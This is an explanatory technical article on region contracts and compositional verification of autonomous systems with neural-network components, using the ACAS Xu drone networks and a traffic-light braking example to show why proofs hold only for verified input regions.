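# Region contracts: why safety proofs for autonomous systems hold only for the inputs that were verified

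## What is a region contract?

A region contract guarantees that the output of one part of a larger system has a stated property if its input lies in a set that someone has checked. Engineers use such guarantees when trying to prove that a car or an aircraft containing neural networks is safe, because they can seldom prove much about a network for all possible inputs at once. Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018) proposed assembling safety proofs for whole autonomous systems from contracts of this kind in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*.

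One of their contracts concerns drones. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, which the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing when they wrote. It takes readings about the drone and a nearby intruder and issues one of five advisories: a weak or strong turn to the left, a weak or strong turn to the right, or "clear of conflict", which means that the drone need not turn. An experimental version leaves the choice to neural networks. Each network receives five numbers, rescaled to a common range: the distance to the intruder, the angle at which it lies, its heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. The contract reads:

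for every input x: if |x − (0.19, 0.31, 0.28, 0.33, 0.33)| ≤ 0.28, then label(x) = clear of conflict

The bars stand for Manhattan distance, the sum of the absolute differences between corresponding numbers in two lists. If the five listed numbers, which describe an encounter, change up or down by a total of no more than 0.28, the network still outputs "clear of conflict". Shifting all five by 0.05 gives a total of 0.25, which is inside the limit. Shifting them all by 0.06 gives 0.30, which is outside it. The network may well output the right advisory for that input too, but this formula doesn't prove it.

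The part before "then" is the contract's assumption, and the part after it is the guarantee. ACAS Xu also uses two readings that appear in neither part, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation and the previous advisory. The designers divided both into steps and used a separate network for each combination, 45 in all. So the contract describes a single network with those two readings held fixed. It helps only if the surrounding software passes the encounter to the right network, an assumption that the formula leaves out.

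### Proving and testing

A component is a part of a system with defined inputs and outputs, such as a camera network, a controller or the vehicle's own dynamics. A neural network is an unusually opaque component, but mathematically it is a function that turns one list of numbers into another. In ACAS Xu, the output is a score for each of the five advisories, and the system selects the advisory with the lowest score. The network has 300 small units arranged in six layers. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives and outputs that sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. Training sets the weights. Once they are fixed, the same input always gives the same output, so it makes sense to try to prove theorems about the function.

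Testing means running the function on chosen inputs and checking the results. Păsăreanu and colleagues had a test set for ACAS Xu of 2,662,704 inputs, arranged in a grid, with known correct advisories. Any grid leaves the inputs between its points untested, and neural networks are known to fail on inputs very close to ones they handle correctly. For example, an image classifier can label a picture correctly but mislabel a copy with noise too faint for a person to see, a change called an adversarial perturbation. The ACAS Xu networks had the same weakness. The analysis found inputs for which a network advised a strong right turn when the correct output was "clear of conflict", and the system's developers confirmed the errors.

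A proof about a region covers every input in it, including those that nobody tested. A program called a verifier searches the whole region, rather than a sample, for a counterexample, here an input within distance 0.28 of the centre that receives a different label. If the verifier proves that no counterexample exists, every input in the set has the property, and the set is a verified region. This problem is NP-complete even for simple networks, which in practice means that the computation required can grow very quickly with the size of the network. The verifier is more likely to reach an answer when the region is small.

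### Why engineers split the proof

The goal is to prove a theorem about the whole aircraft or car, and the neural network is only one part of it. Proving such a theorem in one step is hard even for systems without neural networks. A model checker, a program that explores every state a system can reach, faces state explosion, meaning that the number of states generally grows exponentially with the number of processes running in parallel (Grumberg and Long, 1994, *Model Checking and Modular Verification*). By the early 1990s, techniques that handle whole sets of states at a time could cope with systems of 10<sup>100</sup> states or more, but many realistic designs were still too large to check.

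With cameras, the number of possible inputs is far larger. A colour picture of 1000 by 600 pixels consists of 1,800,000 values, each with 256 possible settings, so Păsăreanu and colleagues count 256<sup>1000×600×3</sup> possible inputs to a car's image classifier, a number with more than four million digits. Its size is less of an obstacle than it seems, because verifiers reason about sets of inputs instead of listing them one by one. The other obstacle Păsăreanu and colleagues name is that there is no agreed formal definition of correctness for a perception network, which would remain a problem even with unlimited computing power. A controller can have a specification such as "brake when the distance falls below this value", but no comparable formula picks out the pixel arrays that show a red light.

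Splitting the system lets engineers verify each component with a tool that suits it, perhaps a software model checker for the controller and another kind of checker for the vehicle's continuous physics, without constructing the combined state space. It also saves work when a component changes. Sharf, Besselink and colleagues (2020) point out in *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for Dynamical Systems* that when one proof covers the whole system, a tiny change to one component forces engineers to start again from the beginning.

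A component on its own rarely has the property that matters. A braking controller does not keep a car out of a junction if the signal it receives is wrong. Its proof has to assume something about the rest of the system, which is why proofs about separate components are written as contracts.

### Contracts and the rule that joins them

A contract is a pair (A, G), where A is an assumption about what a component receives and G is a guarantee about what it then does. *Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts* (Narter, Zhao and Incer, 2026) compares a contract to a component's datasheet. A component implements the contract if it satisfies "A implies G", and an environment is valid for it if the environment satisfies A. One of the paper's examples is a car with automatic emergency braking. The contract for the vehicle's response assumes, among other things, that the speed command stays between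 0 and 6, and guarantees that the actual speed at the next time step is within 0.5 metres per second of the command.

"A implies G" is true whenever A is false, so every component implements a contract whose assumption never holds. A proved contract is therefore useful only to the extent that its assumption is likely to be true. Under the definition that Sharf and colleagues use, one contract refines another if it assumes less and, wherever the other's assumption holds, guarantees at least as much. A drone contract with the same centre and label but a radius of 0.35 would refine the one with radius 0.28, so any proof that relied on the smaller region could use the larger one instead.

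To get from contracts to a theorem about the whole system, one needs a rule of inference. The simplest concerns two components, M1 and M2, and a property P that the whole should have:

- If M1 satisfies P whenever A holds,
- and M2 always satisfies A,
- then M1 and M2 together satisfy P.

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, write this with triples, where ⟨A, M, P⟩ means that any system that contains M and satisfies A also satisfies P. The rule is that ⟨A, M1, P⟩ and ⟨true, M2, A⟩ together imply ⟨true, M1 ∥ M2, P⟩. Here "true" means no assumption, and M1 ∥ M2 is the system formed by connecting the two components. (The 2018 paper misprints the second premise, with P in place of A.) A proof built this way from separate proofs about the components is called a compositional proof.

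*Assumption-Commitment-based Reasoning*, a University of Bremen course handout (Hannemann and Bredereke, 2004), gives a simple example. A component M1 receives two numbers and sends out their sum. M1 does not always send even numbers, since 3 and 4 make 7, but it does if both incoming numbers are assumed to be odd. If M1 receives its inputs from a component M2 that sends only odd numbers, this assumption always holds, so the combined system produces only even numbers without any further assumption.

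Suppose instead that M2 sometimes sends a 4. The statement about M1 is still true, even if M1 then outputs a 7. M1 may also output an even number, if its other input happens to be a 2, but the statement no longer gives any basis for predicting whether the output will be even. The conclusion can omit the assumption only because someone has proved that M2 always meets it, so the argument needs the second premise as much as the first. More elaborate rules let two components rely on each other's guarantees, but this reasoning is circular and needs an extra argument to be sound.

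### Where the idea comes from

In *Contracts for System Design*, Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues (2018) trace contracts to the logic of Robert Floyd and Tony Hoare in the late 1960s, which describes a piece of program by a precondition, a command and a postcondition. If the precondition holds before the command runs, the postcondition holds when it finishes. This works for a program running alone, where values change only when the program changes them.

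A contract that requires its assumption only at the start stops working when programs run side by side, because the assumption then has to hold throughout the run. Hannemann and Bredereke credit Jayadev Misra and Mani Chandy with the first solution, in 1981, for processes that send each other messages. Under it, a process may break its commitment only after its environment has broken the assumption. Jones's 1983 paper *Tentative Steps Toward a Development Method for Interfering Programs* dealt with programs that share memory and can overwrite each other's variables. Jones added two clauses to a program's specification. A "rely-condition" states what the programmer may assume about interference from outside, and a "guarantee-condition" limits the interference that the program itself may cause.

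In *In Transition From Global to Modular Temporal Reasoning about Programs* (1985), Amir Pnueli applied the idea to temporal logic, a language for stating what holds always, eventually or until something else happens. The triples and the two-premise rule above go back to Pnueli's version, as Grumberg and Long present it.

Meyer (1992) popularized the word "contract" in *Applying "Design by Contract"*, a guide for working programmers. Meyer's example is a courier in Paris. The customer pays 100 francs and hands over a parcel of at most 5 kilograms, no more than 2 metres in any dimension, and the courier delivers it within four hours. If the parcel is too heavy, the courier need not deliver it. Similarly, a routine whose precondition fails is "not bound to do anything". Meyer treats a failed precondition as always a bug in the calling program, and a failed postcondition as a bug in the routine.

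That division of blame is harder to apply when contracts cover machines in open environments rather than software, as they widely have since the 2000s. Benveniste and colleagues think much of the benefit to industry comes from exposing hidden assumptions and making someone, such as a car maker or its supplier, responsible for each one. But the drone network's "caller" is a set of sensors pointed at the sky. An intruder that approaches at an angle outside the region has violated no specification, and there is no calling program for an engineer to fix.

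### What the 2018 proposal added

By 2018 there were thus many rules for combining contracts, but finding each contract's assumptions was difficult, and engineers had mostly done it by hand. For conventional components, Păsăreanu, Giannakopoulou and colleagues (2008) had already automated this task with a learning algorithm in *Learning to divide and conquer*. For a neural network, engineers could not write the assumptions even by hand, because they could not state in advance for which images or encounters the network would behave well.

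Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu took the assumptions from data. They group known inputs that lie close together and share a correct label, draw a region around each group, and ask a verifier whether the network assigns that label throughout. Each success yields a contract of the form

if |x − c| < r, then label(x) = label(c)

where c is the centre of the region and r its radius. This is a region contract: a contract whose assumption is that the input lies in a verified region. All the contracts that the verifier confirms, taken together, describe the network in the system-level proof. Where full agreement on the label is too much to ask, the guarantee can be weaker and exclude only one particular mistake. A network that reads traffic lights might have a region in which it never takes green for red, though it sometimes takes green for yellow.

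An assumption obtained like this differs in kind from Meyer's 5-kilogram limit, which a courier can explain and a customer can check on a scale. Nobody would have derived the drone region from an understanding of how aircraft collide. The five numbers at its centre have no special meaning in aviation. They mark where a group of known inputs happened to lie, and the radius of 0.28 is measured by adding up changes in distance, angle and speed as if they were interchangeable.

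Because no definition of correct perception is available, the guarantee uses the label of the known inputs instead. The verifier proves that the network gives the whole region the same label. It doesn't establish that this label is correct throughout the region, which is a hypothesis based on the closeness of the known examples. The hypothesis is fairly safe for the drones, since there were many known inputs and their advisories had been verified. Accepting it for photographs of streets requires more trust.

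In the rest of the proposal, conventional components also get contracts, and a standard model checker combines them all. The authors sketch the result for a car that must stop at a red light. Where a component is too large to verify, they allow testing or simulation instead, but the guarantee is then only empirical. Unlike the drone regions, which are experimental results, the car example is only an illustration, and trials on simulated and real vehicles were still under way when they wrote.

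They also called the evidence from such a proof "conditional", meaning that it establishes the property only for inputs in regions that passed the verifier's check. They therefore wanted guards that monitor the inputs during operation and trigger a fail-safe action when one falls outside those regions. If a drone's encounter lies at distance 0.30 from the centre, and in no other verified region, the proof gives no assurance about the advisory the network will issue.

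## Where does the region condition go when component proofs are combined?

The condition in a region contract is easy to see because it comes before the word "then". When engineers combine the contract with others, the resulting theorem is about a whole vehicle, and its wording need not mention regions. The condition must still appear either in the theorem or as an extra premise that someone must prove. In the 2018 worked example by Păsăreanu and colleagues, the formal proof has it in neither place.

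### The traffic-light proof

The example is an automatic emergency braking system with three components. A neural network classifies camera images by the colour of the traffic light. A braking system takes the network's answer, along with the car's speed and the distance to obstacles, and controls acceleration and braking. The third component, the vehicle, stands for the car's physics and its surroundings. The car should not enter a junction when the light there turns red, and the authors express this in temporal logic as a property P:

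P: at every moment, if x = red, then velocity = 0 within 3 seconds

Here x is the camera image, and "x = red" means that it shows a red light. The formula doesn't fully capture the aim, because it doesn't specify where the car stops. A car that brakes steadily from 50 km/h to a halt in three seconds travels about 21 metres. If the light turns red when the car is 10 metres from the junction, the car can satisfy P and still stop in the middle of the junction. The paper notes that a practical version would also include the distance to the light, which it omits for simplicity.

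They split the system into two parts. M1 is the braking system together with the vehicle, and M2 is the network. The contract for M1 is:

C1: at every moment, if Class = red, then velocity = 0 within 3 seconds

Class is the label M1 receives from the network. P and C1 look almost identical, but P depends on the actual light and C1 depends on the network's label. If the network labels a red light green, C1 doesn't require the car to stop.

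The network's contract, C2, has to connect the two. It collects all the region contracts the verifier has confirmed, each guaranteeing one label for every image close enough to a given centre.

The proof has three premises: M1 satisfies C1, M2 satisfies C2, and C1 and C2 together imply P. If all three are true, the combined system satisfies P. This rule is valid, like the simpler one it extends, so the conclusion can be false only if a premise is false.

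We can test the third premise by trying to derive that the car stops for an image x of a red light. C1 guarantees a stop if Class = red, where Class is the network's label for x. C2 guarantees that this label is red if x lies in a verified region whose centre has the label red. The derivation succeeds only if x lies in such a region, because C2 does not guarantee a red label for any other image.

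P cannot be derived from C1 and C2 alone, because both can be true while P is false. Suppose that the camera delivers a red-light image outside every verified region, the network labels it green, and the car drives on at 50 km/h. C1 is true because Class is not red, and C2 is true because the image lies in none of its regions, but P is false. A model checker given the three formulas and no restriction on x could report this case as a counterexample.

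### The coverage premise

There are two honest ways to repair the proof. Let R be the set of all images that lie in a verified region whose centre has the label red. One repair keeps the premises and weakens the conclusion:

at every moment, if x lies in R, then velocity = 0 within 3 seconds

The other keeps P as the conclusion and adds the missing premise, which can be called the coverage premise:

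at every moment, if x = red, then x lies in R

The chain is then complete, because a red light gives an image in R, C2 gives the label red, and C1 gives the stop. The paper's remark that its evidence is conditional amounts to the weaker conclusion, but the derivation just before it concludes P without restriction.

The weaker conclusion rests only on what engineers can prove with existing tools, but it concerns distances between lists of pixel values, while passengers and regulators want to know about red lights. P concerns red lights, but its coverage premise is far harder to establish than anything else in the proof. That premise covers every image the camera could deliver in front of a red light, including at dusk, in rain, and with a lorry hiding half of the signal. Neither C1 nor C2 restricts which images arrive. In their 2023 paper, Păsăreanu and colleagues judged a formal proof about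 a camera and its network together to be infeasible, because the network is too complex and nobody can precisely model the sensor and the random conditions around it.

It also matters that R contains only regions with the label red. The label of a verified region can be wrong for some of its members, especially when the training data are unrepresentative. *DeepSafe* (Gopinath, Katz and colleagues, 2017), which introduced this way of finding regions, calls such cases "invalid safety regions". If a verified region around pictures of green lights also contains a picture of a red one, C2 guarantees that the network will wrongly label that picture green.

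A different mismatch arises in regions where the verifier has ruled out only one mistake. If it has ruled out only "green" for red-light images, the network may still output "yellow", which C1 doesn't cover. The proof would then need a stronger braking contract, under which the car stops unless the label is green. More generally, P is about lights, C1 about labels and C2 about distances, and someone has to make sure that these fit together. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) similarly argues that contracts are insufficient if the interfaces between components don't preserve the meanings the contracts depend on.

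In 2023, Păsăreanu and colleagues acknowledged this gap in their 2018 paper, writing that "we left open the problem of how to precisely relate the contracts" to properties of the whole system. Their solution uses the safety property to derive the conditions that the network's outputs must satisfy, without using regions of images.

In some systems, engineers can prove the coverage premise. In *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026) study a simulated car on a straight road in a crosswind. A neural network steers the car using the current and previous readings of a position sensor. The verifier checks the network only for readings between −3.25 and 3.25. The rest of the proof shows that any controller that meets the network's specification in this range keeps the car on the road.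 That includes controllers that steer badly at a reading of 4, so the proof also has to show that readings stay within the range, which it does by induction over time.

The final theorem therefore doesn't mention the range. Its two explicit conditions are that the wind shifts by no more than 1 per unit of time and that the sensor is never off by more than 0.25. Engineers can derive the possible readings from these conditions because position, speed and wind obey simple equations, but they have no comparable equations for the pixels of a street scene.

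### Why C2 is a conjunction

Păsăreanu and colleagues describe C2 as "the union of all the constraints" that the verifier has proved. Taken literally, a union would make C2 worthless. Each contract can be treated as the set of input-label pairs it allows, and it allows any label for an input outside its region. If two regions don't overlap, every input is outside at least one of them, so the union of their contracts allows every pair, including a red light with the label green.

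The proof needs the network to satisfy all the contracts at once. C2 is therefore a conjunction of implications: if x is in region 1, it gets the label of region 1, and if x is in region 2, it gets the label of region 2, and so on. The union is in the assumptions. Incer, Benveniste and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli (2023), in *Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, give the conjunction of two contracts (A, G) and (A′, G′) as (A ∪ A′, G ∩ G′). The combined contract applies wherever either assumption holds, and a component has to meet both guarantees. (In their notation, a guarantee counts as met wherever its own assumption fails.)

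Each new region therefore extends the set of inputs for which C2 fixes the label. C2 still does not fix the label of an input outside all the regions, even one halfway between two regions with the same label.

### Unproved and unsafe

An invented example shows the difference between an input that nobody has proved safe and one that is unsafe. A sensor that reports a number x from 0 to 10 replaces the camera, and the light is red whenever x is at least 5. The network outputs "red" when x is at least 5.6 and "green" otherwise, so it is wrong from 5 up to 5.6, but the engineers don't know this. They have verified the label red in two regions, one from 6.2 to 7.8 (centre 7, radius 0.8) and one from 8.3 to 9.7 (centre 9, radius 0.7). The brakes satisfy C1, and a label of "green" lets the car drive on.

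| Reading | In a verified region? | Network's output | What the contracts prove | What the car does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 | Yes | Red | It stops | Stops |
| 8.0 | No | Red | Nothing | Stops |
| 5.3 | No | Green | Nothing | Drives on |

The light is red in all three cases. The readings 8.0 and 5.3 are both unproved, but only 5.3 is unsafe, and the contracts provide no way to tell them apart. An engineer could run the network on 8.0 and see that the answer is right, but that test wouldn't show whether the network is right on 8.01.

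The two regions cover 3 of the 5 units in which the light is red, or 60% of the possible red-light inputs. P is false for this system if a reading such as 5.3 can occur. With the same network and regions, P would be true on a road where every red light produced a reading between 8.5 and 9.5, because the regions would cover 100% of the actual red-light inputs.

An input can lie outside the verified regions for several reasons, and the early drone experiments of Gopinath and colleagues include examples of each:

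- Nobody has checked the area. The known inputs formed 7,100 groups with more than one member, and the researchers ran the verifier only on the 40 densest.
- The verifier ran out of time. It had 12 hours for each group. For three groups it reached no result for any of the wrong labels, and for nine more it ruled out some wrong labels but not others.
- The verifier found a counterexample. This happened in six groups.

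Only a counterexample is evidence against the network, and it doesn't show that every input in the region is unsafe. If the engineers in the invented example tried a third region from 5.1 to 5.9, the verifier might return 5.3, and the whole region would fail even though the network is right from 5.6 to 5.9. A counterexample may also be irrelevant in practice. The developers of the drone networks advised looking for counterexamples in which the intruder's heading and both speeds matched those of nearby inputs that the network handled correctly, since these were more likely to be real errors. In two of the six groups, these restricted searches found none.

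Newer verifiers still have these three kinds of outcome. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that a tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or a correct counterexample, and none for a timeout, an error or the answer "unknown". A tool lost 150 points for a wrong result. When tools disagreed, the organisers accepted a claim of violation only if it came with a valid counterexample, which they could check by running the network on it. A timeout carried no penalty because it makes no claim about the network.

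### True but uninformative

A contract counts as kept when its assumption fails, so every component can keep its contract while the car runs a red light. If the network labels every image green during a drive, C1 is true throughout that drive, even if the brakes have failed. *Being correct is not enough* (Anevlavis, Philippe and colleagues, 2021) points out that such a specification "yields no information on the guarantee" once its assumption fails.

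This matters most when a computer generates a program directly from its specification. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) describes a flight control system that must work as long as fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. When the 101st arrives, the program may stop serving any plane and still satisfy its specification. A trained image network is less likely to behave like this, because its training isn't limited to the verified regions. It may well label most images outside them correctly, but the evidence for that comes from tests, not from the contracts.

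When a user asks Kind 2, a model checker for control software, to prove "A provided B", it also checks whether B can ever occur. Region contracts for images need a similar check, since a region in pixel space might contain hardly any pictures that a camera would take. But a model checker can only determine what occurs in a model, and whether a region contains realistic pictures depends on what cameras record on real roads.

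### One moment or a whole run

A car's camera delivers a stream of images, and sooner or later one of them may fall outside the verified regions. Suppose that this happens only to the 40th image in a run of 100. How much of the guarantee survives depends on how the contract treats time:

- If the contract is "at every moment, if the assumption holds now, the guarantee holds now", it loses only the 40th image.
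- If it is "at every moment, if the assumption has held so far, the guarantee holds now", it still covers the first 39 images but nothing from the 40th onwards, even though the last 60 all lie in verified regions.
- If it is "if the assumption always holds, the guarantee always holds", one lapse voids everything, including the guarantee for the first 39 images.

How long the assumption must have held depends on whether the component has memory. In Kind 2, a function is a component whose output depends only on its current input, and its guarantee may rely on the assumption at the current step alone. The guarantee of a component with memory may rely on the assumption having held at every step so far. A network that classifies each picture separately is a function, so if one picture falls outside the verified region, the guarantee lapses for that picture only.

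A flight computer is different because its output can depend on much earlier events. *Requirements Analysis of a Quad-Redundant Flight Control System* (Backes, Cofer and colleagues, 2015) verifies parts of a NASA design in which four computers check one another. Its contracts require a guarantee only while the assumptions "have always been true". Once a computer in this design has marked an actuator command as failed, the mark stays and the computer sets that command to zero, so a single event at step 40 can still determine the output at step 90.

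The harshest version, in which one lapse voids the whole run, also lets a system escape its guarantee by causing the lapse itself. Bloem and colleagues compare this to a coach who promises to win a match provided that none of the team's players gets injured, and who can keep that promise by injuring one in the last few minutes. Anevlavis and colleagues propose a logic with five truth values instead of two. It distinguishes an assumption that fails only finitely often from one that keeps failing or never holds, so engineers can require that small lapses lead to at most small violations of the guarantee.

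In the traffic-light example, the network labels each image independently, but the car's speed depends on what the brakes did earlier. As written, C1 requires the car to stop within three seconds of a single "red" label, whatever labels follow, so the brakes must stay on even if the network labels the next image green. One image in R is therefore enough to prove that the car will stop. If the camera takes ten images a second and the first red-light image is outside R but the second is in it, the proof still guarantees that the car stops within 3.1 seconds of the first image.

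A controller that releases the brakes whenever the label changes cannot satisfy C1. It might satisfy a weaker contract, under which the car stops if Class stays red for three seconds. The proof would then hold only if every one of about 30 consecutive images lay in R.

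## How are verified regions found, and how much do they cover?

A proof built from region contracts covers only the regions that engineers manage to verify. Gopinath and colleagues' method, DeepSafe, groups known inputs to get candidate regions.

### From known inputs to candidate regions

The grouping builds on k-means, a standard algorithm that divides points into k clusters. It starts from k random centres, assigns every point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats the last two steps until no point changes cluster. K-means ignores labels, so a cluster can mix inputs that need different outputs. DeepSafe sets k to the number of different labels in the data, then reruns k-means inside any cluster with more than one label until every cluster has only one. In a toy example with stars and circles on a plane, the first pass gives two mixed clusters, and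 further splitting gives three clusters of stars and two of circles.

A pure cluster is a finite set of points, so the researchers draw a ball around its mean to get a region. For the radius, they use the average distance from the mean to the cluster's members. A ball that reached the farthest member could have few known inputs near its edge, and the correct label may change there. If the points fill a five-dimensional ball evenly, their average distance from the centre is 5/6 of its radius, so the smaller ball has (5/6)<sup>5</sup>, or about 40%, of the volume.

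They then rank the clusters by density, n/r, where n is the number of known inputs and r is their average distance from the centre, and set the sparse ones aside. They reason that if many inputs with the same label lie close together, the inputs between them probably share that label. The formula measures closeness only roughly, because it divides by a distance rather than a volume. For example, doubling both the radius of a five-dimensional ball and the number of points in it leaves n/r unchanged, although each unit of volume then holds one-sixteenth as many points.

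### The search for a counterexample

Each candidate region has a centre c, a radius r and a label l. For every wrong label l′, the solver receives this query:

there is an x such that |x − c| ≤ r and score(x, l′) ≥ score(x, l)

The solver, Reluplex, tries either to find such an x or to prove that none exists. (The formula assumes that the label with the highest score wins. In the drone networks the lowest score wins, so the comparison has to be reversed.)

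Reluplex builds on the simplex method, a classic algorithm for linear constraints. The drone networks are linear except where a unit switches between outputting zero and outputting its weighted sum. Reluplex solves the linear part first and handles the switches only when needed. Small regions are easier to verify in large part because many units never switch within them, so the solver can treat those units as linear too.

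If no such x exists, l always scores better than l′ in the region, so the region is safe against that one mistake. The drone networks have five advisories, so it takes four such proofs to show full safety, meaning that the network outputs l throughout the region. The researchers start with the label that scores second best at the region's centre, because it is the most likely to beat l somewhere nearby and Reluplex usually finds a counterexample faster than it can prove that none exists.

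The query for a single mistake is stricter than it needs to be. If the region's label is red and the solver looks for green, it may return an image on which green scores higher than red but yellow scores higher than both. The network labels that image yellow, so the query does not prove that the network never outputs green in this region, even though it may never do so.

### Drones and digits

For the drone system, experts listed important values for each of the five readings. Păsăreanu and colleagues formed every combination of these values to make the grid of 2,662,704 inputs, ran the network on all of them, and had the resulting advisories verified. The labels are therefore the network's own answers at the grid points, and the solver tests whether the network gives the same answers between those points.

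The 7,100 clusters with more than one input contained 375 inputs on average, and another 146 had only one. Within its limit of 12 hours each, Reluplex gave these results for the 40 densest:

| Outcome | Clusters |
|---|---|
| Proved safe against every wrong label | 18 |
| Proved safe against some wrong labels, timed out on the others | 9 |
| Timed out on every wrong label | 3 |
| Counterexample found | 6 |

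The published counts add up to 36, leaving four of the 40 clusters unaccounted for. Those 40 were less than 1% of all the clusters, and the researchers chose them as the most promising, so the success rate of roughly one half can't be extended to the rest.

The 2018 paper reports more regions, 177 in total, of which 125 were safe against every wrong label and 52 against particular ones. It doesn't give the number of regions attempted. The two papers also give different sizes for the network. Gopinath and colleagues describe eight hidden layers of 300 units each, or 2,400 units, but the correct figure is 300 in total, in six layers of 50.

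The same method did much worse on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Its 60,000 training images, each with 784 pixels, formed 4,524 clusters with several images and 3,029 with only one. A cluster of one has radius zero, so about 40% of the clusters gave no region worth checking, compared with 2% for the drones. Reluplex found counterexamples for all nine wrong digits in eight of the ten densest clusters, and for eight of the nine in the other two, so none of the ten was fully safe. The researchers converted the counterexamples to pictures to confirm that they were real errors, such as a 1 that scored better as an 8.

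### The size of one region

The drone contract with radius 0.28 shows how little space a region can occupy. A ball in Manhattan distance is a diamond in two dimensions and an octahedron in three. In d dimensions its volume is (2r)<sup>d</sup>/d!, so for this region it is

0.56<sup>5</sup> / 120 ≈ 0.00046

If each scaled reading varies over an interval of length 1, the possible inputs form a box of volume 1, and the region fills about 1/2,200 of it. The paper gives no radius for the other regions, but if all 125 fully safe regions were this large and none overlapped, they would fill about 6% of the box.

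The region has a radius of 0.28, so along any one axis it spans more than half the range of that reading. But if one reading changes by 0.28, the others can't change at all without leaving the region. A box in which every reading could change by 0.28 independently would have 120 times the volume.

Coverage shrinks further because Reluplex can't express Euclidean (straight-line) distance, which involves squares. The researchers had used that distance to cluster the drone inputs, so they kept each cluster's radius but checked the smaller ball that this radius gives in Manhattan distance. They justify this by saying that the Manhattan distance between two points is never larger than the Euclidean distance, which is backwards. For example, a move of 0.3 along one axis and 0.4 along another has Manhattan length 0.7 and Euclidean length 0.5. Their conclusion is still right, because any point within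 Manhattan distance r of the centre is also within Euclidean distance r, so the solver checks only points inside the cluster's ball.

The solver also leaves most of that ball unchecked, because it uses Manhattan rather than Euclidean distance. In five dimensions, a Euclidean ball of radius r has volume (8π²/15)r<sup>5</sup>, and a Manhattan ball of the same radius has volume (32/120)r<sup>5</sup>, which is about 5% as much. An encounter in which all five readings differ from the centre by 0.1 is at Euclidean distance 0.22, inside the cluster's ball, but at Manhattan distance 0.5, far outside the part that the solver checked. If the points fill the original ball evenly, shrinking the radius and then switching to Manhattan distance leaves about 2% of it. Gopinath and colleagues acknowledge that a proof holds only for the portion checked, so "18 safe clusters" means that the central part of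 each of 18 clusters was proved safe.

### What verifiers can handle in 2026

Verifiers have improved greatly since Reluplex appeared in 2017. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), compares 13 tools. The main track had 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a set of inputs, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It encloses the output of each unit between two straight lines and carries these bounds through the network. If the final bounds are too loose to settle the question, it splits the problem into cases and tries again, running many cases in parallel on a graphics processor. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 with no wrong results. Its developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with the AI coding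 agent Claude Code.

The table gives the winner's results on five of the benchmarks:

| Task | Parameters | Numbers per input | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone advisories (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Photographs (VGG16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Photographs (small vision transformers) | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
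| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

Three tools in the competition solved all 186 problems on the drone networks within a limit of 116 seconds per problem. Some of these problems had originally taken days or never finished. This suggests that the 12-hour timeouts in 2017 were due more to the solver than to the regions, although the competition uses ten fixed properties rather than DeepSafe's clusters.

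Size alone doesn't determine whether a network can be verified. VGG16 has about 10,000 times as many parameters as a drone network, yet α,β-CROWN proved all 18 VGG16 properties, in regions that ranged from changes to a single pixel to small changes in every pixel. The vision transformers are tiny by comparison because their designers shrank them to make verification possible, yet α,β-CROWN left more than a third of those problems unsolved. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but that result is hard to assess. The designers had removed the images for which they could find counterexamples, so this benchmark is poor at exposing an unsound tool, and ACT gave ten wrong results elsewhere in the main track.

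Traffic-sign recognition is the closest of these tasks to the traffic-light example, and no tool proved a single region for it. The benchmark takes three images for each of three networks and allows every pixel to change by up to 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15 brightness levels. In 36 of the 45 cases a counterexample shows that the property is false, so even a faster verifier could not prove it. These networks are unusual because nearly all of their weights are restricted to +1 and −1 to save computing power, so the result can't be generalised to all sign recognition.

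Most regions in the competition are boxes in which each input number has its own interval. Some boxes bound values other than pixels, such as the settings of a network that generates images. In the control benchmark, the box is the task's entire bounded state space, so a proof covers every possible input. This is feasible because the state has only two to six numbers.

Engineers can also train a network so that it is easier to verify. Ladner and colleagues report results for six image classifiers trained this way, each checked on 10,000 test images with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The verifier timed out on 5% of the images overall and on 14% for the worst network. One network labelled 83.5% of the test images correctly, and for 66.0% of the test images the verifier also proved that the label stays the same if every pixel changes by up to 2/255 of its range. For networks trained to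 withstand changes of 8/255, the corresponding figures were under 58% and about 35%, so training for wider regions considerably reduced accuracy.

### Working backwards from the output

In DeepSafe, a single counterexample disqualifies a whole region, even if the network is right about nearly all of it. A newer approach starts from the output and computes which inputs lead to it. This set of inputs is called the preimage. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PREMAP*, describe a method that finds a provably safe part of it:

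1. Take a box of inputs and compute a linear formula that never exceeds the margin by which the desired label wins.
2. Keep the points where the formula is at least zero. The label certainly wins there, and these points form a polytope, a body with flat sides.
3. Split the box in two, either along one of the inputs or according to whether a chosen unit is switched on, and repeat both steps on each half. The formula gets closer to the true margin as the pieces shrink.

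Every polytope is a verified region, and stopping early only leaves fewer or smaller regions. In the invented sensor example, where the check from 5.1 to 5.9 failed, this method could still verify most of the readings from 5.6 upwards.

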